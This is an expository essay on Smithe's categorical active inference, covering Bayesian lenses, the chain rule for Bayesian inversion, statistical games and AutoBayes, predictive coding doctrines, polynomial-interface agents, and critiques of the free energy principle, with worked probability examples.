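# Toby St Clere Smithe's categorical active inference and Bayesian lenses as foundations for a theory of agents

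## What is categorical active inference, and why was it developed?

Categorical active inference is a mathematical reconstruction of active inference, the theory that a living thing perceives and acts to reduce the mismatch between its internal model's predictions and its observations. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, developed active inference from the early 2000s onward. The reconstruction is mostly the work of Toby St Clere Smithe, who began it as a doctoral student in experimental psychology at Oxford. His first subject was the brain, which he studied using category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how things compose. The work is also relevant to agent foundations, the search for precise concepts of agency, belief and goals, often in the hope of making AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want) tractable.

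### Active inference

*Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) traces the idea that perception is a kind of inference back to Hermann von Helmholtz, who wrote of unconscious inference in 1867. It follows the idea through David Marr's 1982 account of perception as the recovery of causes from noisy signals to Friston's 2003 work on how networks of neurons could approximate such inference. Active inference extends the idea from perception to action.

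A woman sitting in a room in winter can't observe the temperature directly, but her skin gives her a noisy reading of it. Her *generative model* is her probabilistic model of how hidden causes, such as the temperature, produce these readings. Her *prior*, which is her belief about the temperature before the next reading, has a mean of 21 degrees and a variance of 1. The next reading is 17 degrees, and the difference of 4 degrees is the *prediction error*. She can reduce this error by changing her belief or by changing the world. If the noise in the reading also has a variance of 1, Bayes' rule gives the prior and the reading equal weight and moves her estimate to 19 degrees, which halves the error. She can also light the stove so that the next reading is close to 21.

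How far her estimate moves depends on how firmly she holds the prior. With a variance of 0.04 instead of 1, the same reading moves it only to about 20.85, and nearly the whole error remains. She can't remove that error by thinking further, but she can by lighting the stove. *Compositional Active Inference* (Smithe, 2021) used this mechanism to derive something like a goal from a belief. If a system has a sharply peaked prior over the acceptable range of temperatures and can move around, it will try to stay within that range by minimising its error. On this view, a preference is a prediction that the system holds too firmly to revise. This account is simple but odd, since the woman by the unlit stove presumably knows that she is cold.

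Not all errors can be measured in degrees, so the theory uses *surprise*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an observation. Computing surprise exactly means summing over every state the environment could be in, which is usually infeasible. Active inference therefore uses *free energy* instead, a computable loss equal to the surprise plus the error of the agent's approximate belief. *Beyond the Post Hoc User Study* (2026) explains that the agent extends the same logic into the future when it chooses actions, comparing whole sequences of them by their *expected free energy*. This partly resolves the oddity, because a model can now keep the estimate of the room's current state separate from the readings that the agent expects, or wants, to end up with.

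Predictive coding is a proposal for how a brain could do the perceptual half of this. *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Account of the Bayesian Brain* (Smithe, 2023) describes a typical circuit, in which one group of neurons represents the current prediction of the input and another represents the difference between prediction and input. Predictions travel outward, for instance towards the retina, and errors travel inward. Neuroscientists first developed such models for vision, partly to explain why neural activity might fall as a signal becomes less surprising. The scheme also saves energy, because when the prediction is good, the error can be sent in a much shorter message than the whole signal. Most data compression uses the same principle. The visual cortex is roughly hierarchical, with regions further from the retina dealing in more abstract features, so the natural next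 step is to stack the circuits, with each level predicting the activity of the level below and receiving an error in return. This would account for the two-way wiring that anatomists observe in the cortex.

The woman and the room affect each other only through her boundary. In active inference this boundary is the *Markov blanket*, the variables that separate a system's internal states from the external ones. Hers would include the receptors in her skin, through which the room acts on her, and the muscles she uses to light the stove. Most models fix the blanket as one set of possible observations and one set of possible actions, although even closing one's eyes changes which signals can arrive. Smithe (2024) objects in *Structured Active Inference* that a fixed blanket leaves no standard way to model a person who gets on a bicycle or starts to drive a car.

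### Categories, channels and composition

A category consists of objects, arrows between them, and a rule for joining arrows. The rule combines an arrow from A to B with an arrow from B to C to give an arrow from A to C. The only other requirements are that every object has an arrow to itself that does nothing, and that joining a chain of three arrows gives the same result whichever neighbouring pair is joined first. This definition is useful because many things can serve as arrows, including functions, computer programs and neural circuits.

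In Smithe's work the arrows are often *channels*. A channel is a conditional probability distribution, seen as a process that takes an input and returns a random output. (The literature also uses the term "Markov kernel", which a post by the CyberCat Institute (2024) on joint work with Smithe calls an unnecessarily fancy synonym.) Suppose that frost outside leaves the room cold with probability 0.6 and warm with probability 0.4, and that the woman shivers with probability 0.9 in a cold room and 0.2 in a warm one. Composing the two channels gives the probability that she shivers when there is frost:

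0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

The result is a channel directly from weather to shivering. The room no longer appears because the sum runs over both of its states. When the sets are finite, composing channels is matrix multiplication.

Every arrow has a *type*, given by the objects at its two ends, and two arrows compose only if the first ends at the object where the second begins. A *functor* translates one category into another while preserving composition, so translating two arrows and then composing them gives the same result as composing them first and then translating. For predictive coding, Smithe plans to put statistical models in one category and the dynamical systems that perform inference in another, then build a functor between them. The functor would let researchers translate a large model by translating its parts.

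### Smithe's two complaints

Smithe's doctorate began as a study of the "cognitive map", the brain's picture of how its surroundings are laid out, but the thesis contains little of that study. According to Smithe, it soon became clear that there was no coherent framework for it. He complains that each research group has its own language and questions, and that nobody can reliably carry a concept from one group to another, or even from one year to the next, except through informal translation. In his 2021 talk, he asked how models relate or plug together, how groups can translate each other's ideas, and how researchers can stop reinventing concepts.

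His other complaint is that authors typically derive the equations of motion for each new hierarchical model from scratch, although the terms for each level can be added together. In hierarchical predictive coding under the free energy principle (Friston's wider thesis that brains, and perhaps all living systems, minimise free energy), a quantity F*ᵢ* drives the dynamics of level *i*, and the sum F*ᵢ* + F*ᵢ₊₁* drives levels *i* and *i*+1 together. Smithe calls the repeated derivation redundant, and a compositional formalism would have made it unnecessary. Two years later, in *AutoBayes*, Smithe and Perin (2025) similarly complain that machine learning researchers derive loss functions for complex models by hand.

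The complaint about equations is the stronger of the two, because mathematics can settle whether the loss of a composite model follows from the losses of its parts.

The complaint about language is harder to assess. Smithe acknowledges that categorical ideas had appeared in biology by 1958 and in cognitive science by 1987 without unifying either field. He thinks this was because they were abstract and unconnected to mainstream tools. A common language also helps only the people who learn it, and the thesis spends about sixty pages teaching basic category theory to neuroscientists.

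### From open games to VERSES

The technical idea dates from a 2018 workshop in Oxford on open games, a compositional form of game theory that builds large games from smaller ones. Smithe noticed there that predictive coding had the same abstract structure. Moves pass forward and payoffs come back in an open game, much as predictions pass one way and errors return in predictive coding. By his own account, he took longer than he should have to formalise this similarity. He first spoke about categorical active inference to Friston's group in March 2020. That May, the preprint *Bayesian Updates Compose Optically* proved the central result, that one can invert a composite model by composing the inversions of its parts. In a seminar that August, *Active Inference and Compositional Cybernetics*, Smithe (2020) asked how to construct a system that plays the games we study.

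Smithe then wrote two long preprints titled *Compositional Active Inference*. The first, in 2021, introduced Bayesian lenses, which pair a model with its inversion, and statistical games, which score the result. The second, in 2022, covered how to turn such models into systems that run in time. *Polynomial Life* (Smithe, 2021), written for the 2021 conference on applied category theory, treated sensations as signals arriving at a body's surface and actions as changes in the body's configuration. Smithe had a full draft of the thesis in December 2022, but shortly before submitting it he saw a better way to set up statistical games and rewrote that part, so the final version dates from 2023.

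By then Smithe was working at VERSES, a company that develops intelligent software and has Friston as its chief scientist. *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2022) already lists him there. In *Structured Active Inference*, an extended abstract from June 2024, he formally defines an agent and promises a full paper soon, which does not seem to have appeared. In *AutoBayes*, from March 2025, he and his VERSES colleague Marco Perin turn to machine learning and leave the implementation for later. It appears to be his latest preprint, although *Active Inference in String Diagrams* (Tull, Kleiner and Smithe, 2025), which had circulated since 2023, came out in final form afterwards.

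In February 2025, Smithe wrote in the comments under *Category Theorists in AI* (Baez, 2025) that he had started the work during his doctorate and continued it on a grant from the Foundational Questions Institute through the Topos Institute, a category theory centre in Berkeley. He said VERSES was now funding the work, and he counted himself on the industrial side. It is unclear whether he is still at VERSES in late 2026.

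### The link to agent foundations

People who work on agent foundations suspect that alignment is hard partly because nobody can say exactly what an agent, a belief or a goal is. *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) gives a typical route to safety: clear up the confusions about agency and abstraction, use the clearer concepts to interpret an AI system's internals, and then look among the system's internal concepts for a good target to align it to. Active inference already has a candidate definition for each term. For example, it treats beliefs as probability distributions and goals as firmly held predictions. These researchers therefore have a clear reason to want a version with exact definitions and rules for assembling large agents from small ones.

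AI safety researchers and applied category theorists met in May 2021 at a three-week online summit, which the Topos Institute ran with $50,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund. The Topos Institute's *Finding the Right Abstractions* (2021) says the summit was held because many people in AI safety felt a need for better abstractions of intelligence, agency and optimization, and applied category theory had tools for making abstractions. The summit grew out of exchanges with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which does mathematical research on the safety of smarter-than-human AI. In *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary*, Hirsh thinks it highly unlikely that general AI would lead to human flourishing without solid mathematical foundations. Hirsh offers no argument for this, though much of the case for agent foundations depends on it.

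In a talk on 12 May, Smithe asked how adaptive systems find abstractions. He sketched a system that can improve its predictions by updating its beliefs, revising the structure of its model, changing its own shape, or coupling itself to part of the world and changing that part. Given strong initial beliefs, he said, such a system displays volition. His slides never mention AI safety. The closest they come is one of the open questions listed at the end, which is whether a formal logic could be used to encode constraints on the behaviour of active systems.

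The thesis's stated aim is to lay the groundwork for a "well-typed" cognitive science and computational neuroscience, and its main contribution is a formal account of predictive coding circuits. Smithe says in the introduction that it does not reach a general theory of active inference, and leaves action and planning to a final chapter on future work. Nor does the thesis try to solve AI alignment. The explicit promise of safer artificial agents comes a year later, in *Structured Active Inference*.

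## How do Bayesian lenses and statistical games build large inferences from small ones?

A generative model maps causes to observations, but perception has to infer causes from observations. Smithe's central result concerns how to invert a long model given the inverse of each of its channels. Exact inversion usually takes too much computation, so he also needs a way to score approximate inversions, and these scores are harder to combine than the inversions themselves.

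### The chain rule for Bayesian inversion

Suppose it rains on 20% of days. The ground is wet with probability 0.9 if it rains and 0.1 if it doesn't, and a sensor beeps with probability 0.8 if the ground is wet and 0.1 if it isn't. The channel from rain to ground is *c*, and the channel from ground to beep is *d*. Someone indoors hears a beep and wonders whether it has rained.

Bayes' rule turns a channel around. Given a prior π over the causes x, the Bayesian inversion of *c* is a channel from observations y back to causes:

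inv(c, π)(x | y) = c(y | x) π(x) / Σ c(y | x′) π(x′)

The sum runs over every possible cause x′. The listener could treat everything between rain and beep as a single channel. Rain then leads to a beep with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73, and a day without rain does so with probability 0.17. The direct answer is

0.2 × 0.73 / (0.2 × 0.73 + 0.8 × 0.17) = 0.146 / 0.282 = 0.518

The listener could also go back one step at a time. Before the beep, the model predicts wet ground with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. This is the *pushed-forward prior*, the belief about the ground that follows from the belief about rain. Inverting the sensor at this prior raises the probability of wet ground to 0.26 × 0.8 / 0.282 = 0.738. Inverting *c* gives rain a probability of 0.692 if the ground is wet and 0.027 if it's dry. Since the listener is still unsure about the ground, the last step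 averages these two numbers:

0.738 × 0.692 + 0.262 × 0.027 = 0.518

The two calculations always agree, and this is the chain rule:

inv(c then d, π) = inv(d, π pushed through c) then inv(c, π)

The rule depends on inverting the sensor at the right prior. An engineer who knew nothing about the weather might use a uniform prior, giving wet and dry ground equal probability. The beep would then raise the probability of wet ground to 0.889, and the engineer would get the wrong probability of rain, 0.618. A sensor therefore has a family of inversions, one for each prior. A Bayesian lens combines the forward channel with this family. Composing two lenses means sending the prior forward through the first channel, using the result to select the second channel's inversion, and then applying the inversions in reverse order.

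The word "lens" comes from database programming, where a lens pairs a way to view part of a record with a way to update it. Programmers usually want a value they have just written to come back unchanged. Smithe shows in his thesis that Bayesian lenses break this law, because an update mixes the observation with the prior instead of overwriting it. After one beep, the rain model predicts another with probability 0.46, not 1, for example from an identical sensor on a different patch of ground whose chance of being wet depends only on whether it rained. Bayesian lenses still satisfy a weaker law, under which the updated beliefs average out to the prior of 0.2 if beeps arrive exactly as often as the model predicts, 28.2% of the time.

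Backpropagation, the method that trains neural networks, uses a chain rule with the same structure. For example, if we square 2 and then cube the result, the derivative of the cube is 48 at the intermediate value 4, the derivative of the square is 4 at the starting value 2, and their product, 192, is the derivative of the whole function at 2. Evaluating the cube's derivative at 2 instead of 4 would be the same mistake as inverting the sensor at 0.5 instead of 0.26. But backpropagation sends only a single point forward, which takes little computation, while Bayesian inversion sends a whole probability distribution.

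### A folk theorem and its gaps

Jules Hedges, a computer scientist at the University of Strathclyde, conjectured the chain rule in 2019 while talking to Smithe, who proved it a few months later. In the CyberCat Institute post, Hedges calls it "extremely folkloric". A few people already knew it, but Hedges and Smithe couldn't find it written down in any one place. Hedges thinks it should have been known by the 1950s. The proof needs little more than Bayes' rule, so the result is interesting for what one can do with it. Hedges had assumed that probabilistic programming languages, which let people write statistical models as programs, already used the chain rule, but they turned out to treat each model as one block.

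Hedges gives the first publication as Braithwaite, Hedges and Smithe (2023), *The Compositional Structure of Bayesian Inference*. But in *Approximate Inference via Fibrations of Statistical Games* (2023), Smithe credits his earlier conference paper *Cyber Kittens* (2021) with introducing Bayesian lenses and observing the rule.

The joint paper does close a gap in the chain rule, which concerns observations with probability zero. If the listener is certain that the ground is dry, and the sensor never beeps on dry ground, then a beep has probability zero. Bayes' rule divides by zero, and any belief about rain counts as a valid inversion. Two valid inversions can therefore disagree about impossible observations, and the chain rule holds only up to such disagreements. Braithwaite and colleagues make the type of the backward channel depend on the prior, so that it accepts only observations that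 are possible under the model. Braithwaite and Hedges had already developed this idea in *Dependent Bayesian Lenses* (2022). With this change the inversion is unique and the rule is exact, at least for finite sets and Gaussian distributions, where the necessary mathematical objects exist. The change is less useful to the listener than to the mathematician, because a real sensor may beep when a beep is impossible under the model, and the typed inversion then gives no belief at all.

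A more practical gap appears when channels run in parallel. Suppose two neighbouring gardens always get rain together, and each has its own ground and sensor, with independent errors. If both sensors beep, the correct probability of rain is 0.82. Inverting each garden's model separately gives only 0.518 for each, because each inversion uses only its own garden's prior, which leaves out the link between the two. Smithe points out this failure in the thesis. Good local inversions are enough for channels in sequence, but inverting parallel channels also requires the correlations between their causes.

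### Scoring an approximate inversion

Hedges says the chain rule computes posteriors efficiently if one already knows the inversion of each factor, which is "still a big if". The definition of a Bayesian lens therefore allows any backward channel of the right type, whether or not it is correct. A statistical game adds a loss function that measures how well the lens performs.

*Compositional Active Inference I* (Smithe 2022), the revised version of his 2021 preprint, makes the loss depend on the lens's surroundings, described by a *context*, an idea he takes from compositional game theory. A context consists of a prior and a *continuation*, a function that turns the lens's prediction into the observations that come back. For the sensor, the prior is 0.26 for wet ground, and the continuation returns the beep. For the rain channel, the prior is 0.2, and the continuation contains the rest of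 the system. It passes the prediction of 0.26 for wet ground through the sensor and returns 0.738 after the beep. Each game thus has its own local problem, made from the other game and the outside world. One scores the two games separately and adds the results.

The 2023 version replaces the continuation with the observation itself, so that a loss takes only a prior and an observation. This is simpler, but a fixed observation can't represent an environment that reacts to what the system predicts. For an observation z, the losses combine as follows:

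loss of (c then d) at (π, z) = loss of d at (π pushed through c, z) + average loss of c at (π, y)

The average weights each value of the intermediate variable y by its probability under the approximate inversion of *d*. In the example, a bad inference about rain from wet ground counts for more when the sensor's inversion makes wet ground likely.

A natural loss is the *relative entropy* between the approximate posterior q and the exact posterior p:

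D(q, p) = Σ q(x) [log q(x) − log p(x)]

It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The obvious trouble is that one needs the exact posterior to compute it. Free energy gets round this by adding the surprise of the observation:

F = D(q, p) − log P(y)

Both terms on the right contain P(y), the expensive sum in Bayes' rule, but it cancels when one writes them out:

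F = Σ q(x) [log q(x) − log c(y | x) − log π(x)]

The system already has everything this last formula needs, which is its guess, its model and its prior. If the listener uses the model that goes straight from rain to beep and guesses 0.4 for rain instead of 0.518, the free energy is 1.294 nats. The surprise of the beep accounts for 1.266 nats and the bad guess for 0.028. The listener can lower the free energy to 1.266 nats by improving the guess, but must improve the model to lower it further.

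### Why the intermediate variable matters

With ordinary composition, the error of a composite inversion can differ from the combined error of its steps. Suppose the inversion of the sensor gives wet ground a probability of 0.70 instead of 0.738, while the inversion from ground to rain is exact. The sensor step is off by 0.0035 nats. The final estimate for rain is 0.493 instead of 0.518, an error of only 0.0013 nats, because summing over the states of the ground hides part of the mistake.

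Errors in the two steps can cancel completely, so that the final result shows no error. If the sensor step stays at 0.70 and the other step gives rain on wet ground a probability of 0.728 instead of 0.692, the listener arrives at the correct probability of rain, exactly 0.518, even though both steps are wrong.

Smithe deals with this through copy-composition, which keeps the ground in the answer:

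(c then d, keeping y)(y, z | x) = c(y | x) d(z | y)

Ordinary composition sums this expression over y. If the listener instead has to report a joint belief about rain *and* ground, the first mistake produces an error of the full 0.0035 nats, and the pair of cancelling mistakes produces an error of 0.0057 nats. In both cases, the joint error equals the sensor step's error plus the average error of the rain step. Local losses therefore add up exactly to the error about the whole chain of causes, so a listener who only cares about rain may work to remove errors that don't affect the answer.

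Copy-composition also complicates the mathematics. Joining a channel to one that does nothing should change nothing, but copy-composition leaves behind an extra copy of a variable. Smithe has to move from categories to bicategories, which add a layer of arrows between arrows, to keep track of these copies.

The thesis uses this extra layer to define *loss models*, which are rules that assign a loss to every lens in some family in a way that respects composition. In a *strict* loss model, combining the losses of the parts gives exactly the loss of the whole. In a *lax* one, the two can differ by a specified correction term. Relative entropy is strict, but surprise is only lax. In the rain example, the surprise of the beep is 1.27 nats for the whole model. Combining the parts gives 2.34 nats, because the rain channel adds an average of 1.07 nats for the surprise of the ground's condition, which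 nobody observed. Free energy is also lax because it includes the surprise term.

That result is awkward for a project that started partly from the complaint that researchers keep deriving free energies by hand. The correction is large, at 1.07 on a loss of 1.27.

### AutoBayes

Two years later, Smithe and Perin fixed this in *AutoBayes*, the latest form of the framework. They write that the earlier definitions of statistical games lacked the right compositional structure, and they split the loss into energy and entropy, which combine differently. The *energy* of a channel is −log c(y | x), which is higher when the cause x makes the observation y less likely. Energies add when channels are composed. The *entropy* measures how spread out the approximate posterior is, and combines through the averaging rule above. The loss is the average energy minus the entropy. The prior becomes a separate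 game with its own energy, −log π(x), so that it isn't counted twice.

With exact inversions and a beep, the pieces of the rain model come out as follows.

| Piece | Contribution to free energy (nats) |
|---|---|
| Sensor | 0.193 |
| Rain channel, averaged over the ground | 0.132 |
| Prior on rain | 0.941 |
| Whole model | 1.266 |

The total exactly equals the surprise of the beep. If the sensor's inversion is again wrong, at 0.70, the total rises by the joint error, 0.0035, to 1.269. Free energy therefore now has an exact chain rule, which settles the complaint about hand-derived losses, at least mathematically.

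Training the whole model requires more than each piece's own gradient, the direction in which that piece's loss changes fastest. The loss of the sensor step depends on the rain channel, which supplies its prior, and the loss of the rain step depends on the sensor's inversion, which supplies its observations. Adjusting either piece therefore changes the other's loss, so the separate gradients don't add up to the gradient of the whole. Smithe and Perin say that an implementation can account for the missing terms mechanically.

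The computation needed to push priors forward is probably the bigger obstacle. Exact inversion takes about as much, so pushing priors forward needs approximations of its own. A prior may also start in a convenient family, such as the Gaussians, and no longer belong to it after passing through a channel. One then has to replace it with the nearest convenient distribution, and the chain rule no longer guarantees the result.

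*AutoBayes* contains worked examples on paper, including the standard expectation-maximisation algorithm, but no software or experiments. It leaves implementation to later work, which doesn't seem to have appeared. A Julia package for compositional Bayesian inference, *AlgebraicInference.jl* (2023), predates the paper and doesn't implement it. Jacobs, Széles and Stein (2025) work on the same general problem in *Compositional Inference for Bayesian Networks and Causality*, which identifies renormalisation, the division by the total probability of the evidence, as the main challenge. That total, 0.282 in the rain example, is easy to compute for two binary variables but infeasible for thousands. Until someone runs *AutoBayes* on a model of that size, the comparison with backpropagation rests on the form of the equations.

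### Learning to predict and to infer together

So far the forward channels have been correct and fixed, and only the inversions have had to be learned. Hedges calls this passive inference. In this setting, if one trains the inversion nearest the observations until it converges, then the one behind it, and so on, the composite provably reaches the exact posterior. Hedges and Smithe conjecture that the composite also reaches it if all the inversions train at once, each at its own pace. This would be useful in practice because the training could run in parallel.

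They expect problems when a system learns its predictions and its inversions at the same time. Suppose the listener's untrained model predicts wet ground on half of all days. A sensor inversion fitted to this model assigns wet ground a probability of 0.889 after a beep. If the model then improves and predicts wet ground with probability 0.26, the inversion is out of date, and until it is updated, the listener assigns rain a probability of 0.618 after a beep. Meanwhile, the rain channel has been learning from the inflated reports of wet ground. The weather never changes, so the problem comes entirely from two learners adjusting to each other.

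The CyberCat Institute post conjectures that, with this kind of feedback, a system that learns both together may never arrive at true beliefs, even if the world stays the same. In the formal version of the conjecture, this can happen even when the predictions converge to the right channels. That is a little puzzling, because once the predictions have settled, what remains looks a lot like passive inference. Hedges blames the nonlinear way each inversion depends on its prior, but gives no proof or worked counterexample. Hedges also hopes that the interaction between the parts could be a source of intelligence and creativity, but admits that nothing is yet known about how it behaves.

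It is unclear whether anyone has since proved or tested the conjecture. *AutoBayes* makes the dependence between the parts explicit in its gradients, but Smithe and Perin prove nothing about whether learning converges.

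## How does the framework turn a statistical model into an agent?

A Bayesian lens relates beliefs to observations, but nothing in it changes over time. A brain has to make inferences gradually, and an agent also has to act on them. Smithe adds gradual inference in the last technical chapter of his thesis. A year later, *Structured Active Inference* defines an agent as a generative model joined to a controller.

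### Beliefs that move

Smithe defines an *approximate inference doctrine* as a structure-preserving rule that turns statistical models into dynamical systems that perform inference. His main example, the *Laplace doctrine*, covers channels with Gaussian noise and formalises a standard model of predictive coding. For each channel, Smithe builds a system that stores the mean of its current belief and shifts it a little at each step, in the direction that lowers the free energy fastest. The entropy of a Gaussian depends on its variance and not its mean, so only the energy term of the free energy affects this direction.

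Suppose a hidden quantity x has a prior with mean 0 and variance 1. A sensor reports x plus noise of variance 1, and its reading is 2. Up to a constant, the energy is

E(x) = (2 − x)² / 2 + x² / 2

The two terms penalise a belief for being far from the reading and far from the prior. The downhill direction is −E′(x) = (2 − x) − x, so with a step size of 0.1 the rule is

new x = x + 0.1 × [(2 − x) − x]

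Starting from 0, the belief moves to 0.2, then 0.36, then 0.488, and settles at 1, the exact posterior mean, where the two errors balance. Each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance, so the belief reaches about 0.89 after ten steps. With a step size above 1, it would overshoot by more each time. The variance is the inverse of the energy's curvature. The curvature here is 2, which gives the exact posterior variance of 0.5.

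In the general rule, each error is divided by its variance, so that unreliable signals count for less. If the sensor's noise had a variance of 4, the belief would settle at 0.4. (The thesis gives the squared terms of the energy minus signs. Taken literally, these would send the belief from 0 to −0.2 and then further away, but the update rule in the thesis is correct.)

The Laplace doctrine leaves the forward channel fixed. A variant, the *Hebb-Laplace doctrine*, also adjusts the strength of the connection that generates the prediction, by an amount proportional to the error times the activity. For example, if the prediction is a weight times x, with the weight at 1 and the belief settled at 1, the remaining error is 1 and the next step raises the weight to 1.1. (Here the sign slip does affect the thesis's rule, which would lower the weight.) Smithe notes that the weights change as fast as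 the beliefs, although synapses should change more slowly than neural activity.

### Joining the circuits

Now suppose that x has a cause of its own, w, with a prior of mean 0 and variance 1, and that x equals w plus noise of variance 1. The sensor works as before and reads 3. We can derive the update rules for x and w from the energy of the whole model, or we can build a circuit for each channel that uses only the errors next to it, then connect the circuits. Both methods move x in proportion to (3 − x) − (x − w), and w in proportion to (x − w) − w. The values settle at x = 2 and w = 1, which are again the exact posterior means.

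Smithe proves that the two routes agree for chains of Gaussian channels of any length, whereas a simulation can check only one network at a time. For these circuits, the proof also removes the need for the repeated derivations Smithe complained about, and it gives a mathematical basis for predictive coding's explanation of the cortex's two-way wiring.

The proof depends on the *mean-field* assumption that the approximate belief leaves out correlations between variables. In the example with w, the exact posterior variance of each variable is 2/3, and their correlation is 1/2. The doctrine gives each a variance of 1/2 and no correlation, so the system is overconfident even though its means are right. Smithe argues that earlier authors could build their hierarchical models piece by piece only because they made this assumption.

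Some of the mathematics is also unresolved. The doctrine is not quite a functor, because it doesn't translate a channel that does nothing into a system that does nothing. The proof uses copy-composition where the rest of the thesis uses ordinary composition, and Smithe leaves this mismatch to ongoing work.

### Perception without action

So far the system only perceives. Smithe calls the doctrines "inherently perceptual" and admits that the generative models are static. The system updates its belief about x, but its model doesn't describe how x might change or how an action might change it. The system therefore can't use the model to plan an action such as opening a door.

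Active inference usually encodes plans in the prior, as a distribution over whole sequences of states. That distribution must then represent the agent's goals and the expected free energy of each course of action. Smithe finds it crude to hide so much in one undifferentiated distribution. He asks, "What is the type of a plan?", and leaves the question for future work.

Smithe had already sketched a simpler kind of action in *Polynomial Life*, where a system has a statistical model of its own bodily configuration as well as of incoming signals. The system acts by sampling a configuration from its own predictions and adopting it, as when a hedgehog rolls into a ball, and then observes the result. A firm prior drives such a system to act, but Smithe warns against making the prior perfectly certain, because the system would then stop updating its beliefs and its actions would no longer depend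 on the state of the world.

### A door with two sides

*Structured Active Inference* starts by describing a system's boundary as a polynomial interface, which lists the outputs the system can produce and, for each output, the inputs it can then accept. Each output contributes one term, whose exponent is the number of inputs available with that output. The variable y is only a placeholder.

Suppose the woman wants to leave the room. If she sees that the door is open, she can walk through it or close it. If she sees that it is closed, she can only open it. The interface belongs to her generative model, which puts out observations and takes in actions, so it has one term with two inputs and one term with a single input:

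p = y² + y

Her controller needs the opposite interface, which Smithe writes as [p, y]. Its output is a complete policy, meaning one permitted action for each possible observation, and its input is the observation that actually arrives. There are 2 × 1 = 2 policies: she opens a closed door in both, and either walks through an open door or closes it. There are also two possible observations, so

[p, y] = 2y²

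Classical active inference uses fixed sets, here two observations and three actions, which would give 3² = 9 policies. Seven of these include something impossible, such as walking through a closed door. A modeller would have to rule them out separately, for example by giving them a very low score, whereas they can't be expressed with the polynomial interface.

Smithe's Definition A1 then says that an agent with interface p consists of two things:

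- a generative model over p, with some set S of hidden states;
- a controller over [p, y], whose own state is a probability distribution over S.

The controller's state is thus a belief. One map, the policy, turns this belief into an output, and another turns the belief and an observation into a new belief. Suppose the door is stiff and the woman's model gives each attempt to open it a 0.8 chance of working. After one attempt, she believes with probability 0.8 that the door is open. Her policy is then to walk through if it is open and try again if it is closed. She looks, and the second map updates her belief.

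When the model and the controller are joined, no inputs remain open, so the pair can run on its own. The agent imagines the consequences of its policy by running the pair. The real door is the generative process, which is not part of the definition of an agent. If the door is locked, the woman's model is wrong, but she is still an agent.

### Is a thermostat an agent?

Definition A1 fixes the types of an agent's parts but doesn't require them to work well. A controller has the right type even if it ignores every observation, always believes that the door is open with probability 0.5 and always closes an open door. A controller with a policy chosen at random also has the right type. Smithe identifies the belief-updating map with inference because it has the same inputs and outputs as Bayesian inversion, but a map can have those inputs and outputs without obeying Bayes' rule. Minimising expected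 free energy is an added condition, which he mentions before the definition but doesn't include in it.

This is normal for a type. A program that returns every list unchanged has the same type as one that sorts lists, and programmers still find the type useful. But this limits the definition's use in agent foundations, where people want to know which systems are agents.

A thermostat shows the problem. Suppose it reads "cold" or "warm" and can switch a heater on or off. Then p = 2y² and [p, y] = 4y², which means four policies and two readings. If the thermostat's generative model has only one hidden state and always predicts "cold", only one belief is possible, so the controller also has only one state. If that state outputs the policy "on if cold, off if warm", the system behaves exactly like an ordinary thermostat and fully meets Definition A1.

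Adding expected free energy doesn't exclude the thermostat. In a model where nothing ever changes, all four policies have the same score, so the thermostat's policy is as good as any. With a better model and a preference for a comfortable room, we could distinguish good thermostats from bad ones, but still not thermostats from agents.

Smithe may not mind this. Keeping a variable such as temperature within an acceptable range is one of the basic examples in *Polynomial Life*, and he wants a theory of adaptive systems in general. On that view, a person differs from a thermostat in how rich the model is and how far ahead the controller plans. Both are matters of degree, and the definition sets no threshold for either.

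### The universality conjecture

Definition A1 requires someone to supply the model and the controller. Friston's free energy principle is meant to derive them from the system's physics instead. On this view, the internal states of any system with a Markov blanket behave as if they encoded beliefs about the outside world.

Smithe proposes to state this as a *universal property*, a way of characterising a construction as the best of its kind. A doctrine R turns each statistical game g into a dynamical system R(g) that plays it. He looks for a functor L in the other direction, which would assign a game L(s) to each random dynamical system s. The two functors should form an *adjunction*:

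maps from L(s) to g ↔ maps from s to R(g)

The arrow stands for a one-to-one correspondence that respects composition. Each map from s into a system that plays some game g would come from exactly one map out of L(s). This would make L(s) the canonical description of s as something that performs inference.

The idea appears in *Polynomial Life*, where Smithe calls it ongoing research, and it is still a conjecture in the thesis. He doesn't construct L. Even a proof might show less than the principle's supporters hope, because the canonical game of some systems could be trivial. Smithe says the work might instead reveal what conditions a successor to the principle would have to satisfy.

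### Objections to the free energy principle

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) raise the most damaging mathematical objections in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*. They examine Friston's 2013 argument and find two definitions of a Markov blanket in the literature. The first requires that the internal and external variables don't appear in each other's equations of motion. The second requires that these variables are statistically independent once the blanket's state is known. They give counterexamples showing that neither definition implies the other.

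They also give a counterexample to the lemma that a system's motion can be rewritten as descent on a free energy. A later step also fails. Friston infers that the system's belief equals the exact posterior because the gradient of the difference between them is zero, but a difference can be constant without being zero.

Some later versions of the principle add a condition that removes certain circular flows between variables. Oddly, combining this condition with the first definition of a blanket prevents sensory variables from influencing internal ones directly. In the cold room, the woman's skin could affect her brain only through her muscles, and her muscles could affect the room only through her skin.

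Friston and two colleagues replied to this critique in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020), and the mathematics has continued to change. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021), Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues tested newer versions on the simplest suitable systems, which have linear equations, random noise and weak coupling. The required conditions held only for a very narrow range of parameters, and only when perception and action were symmetric in a way that would be highly unusual in a living thing.

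Aguilera and colleagues also object that, even when the conditions hold, the principle describes the average motion for a given blanket state, while the motion of a particular system depends on its history. Averaged over many evenings, the woman may warm up whenever her skin is at 17 degrees, but what happens on any one evening also depends on whether the stove has just been lit or has just gone out.

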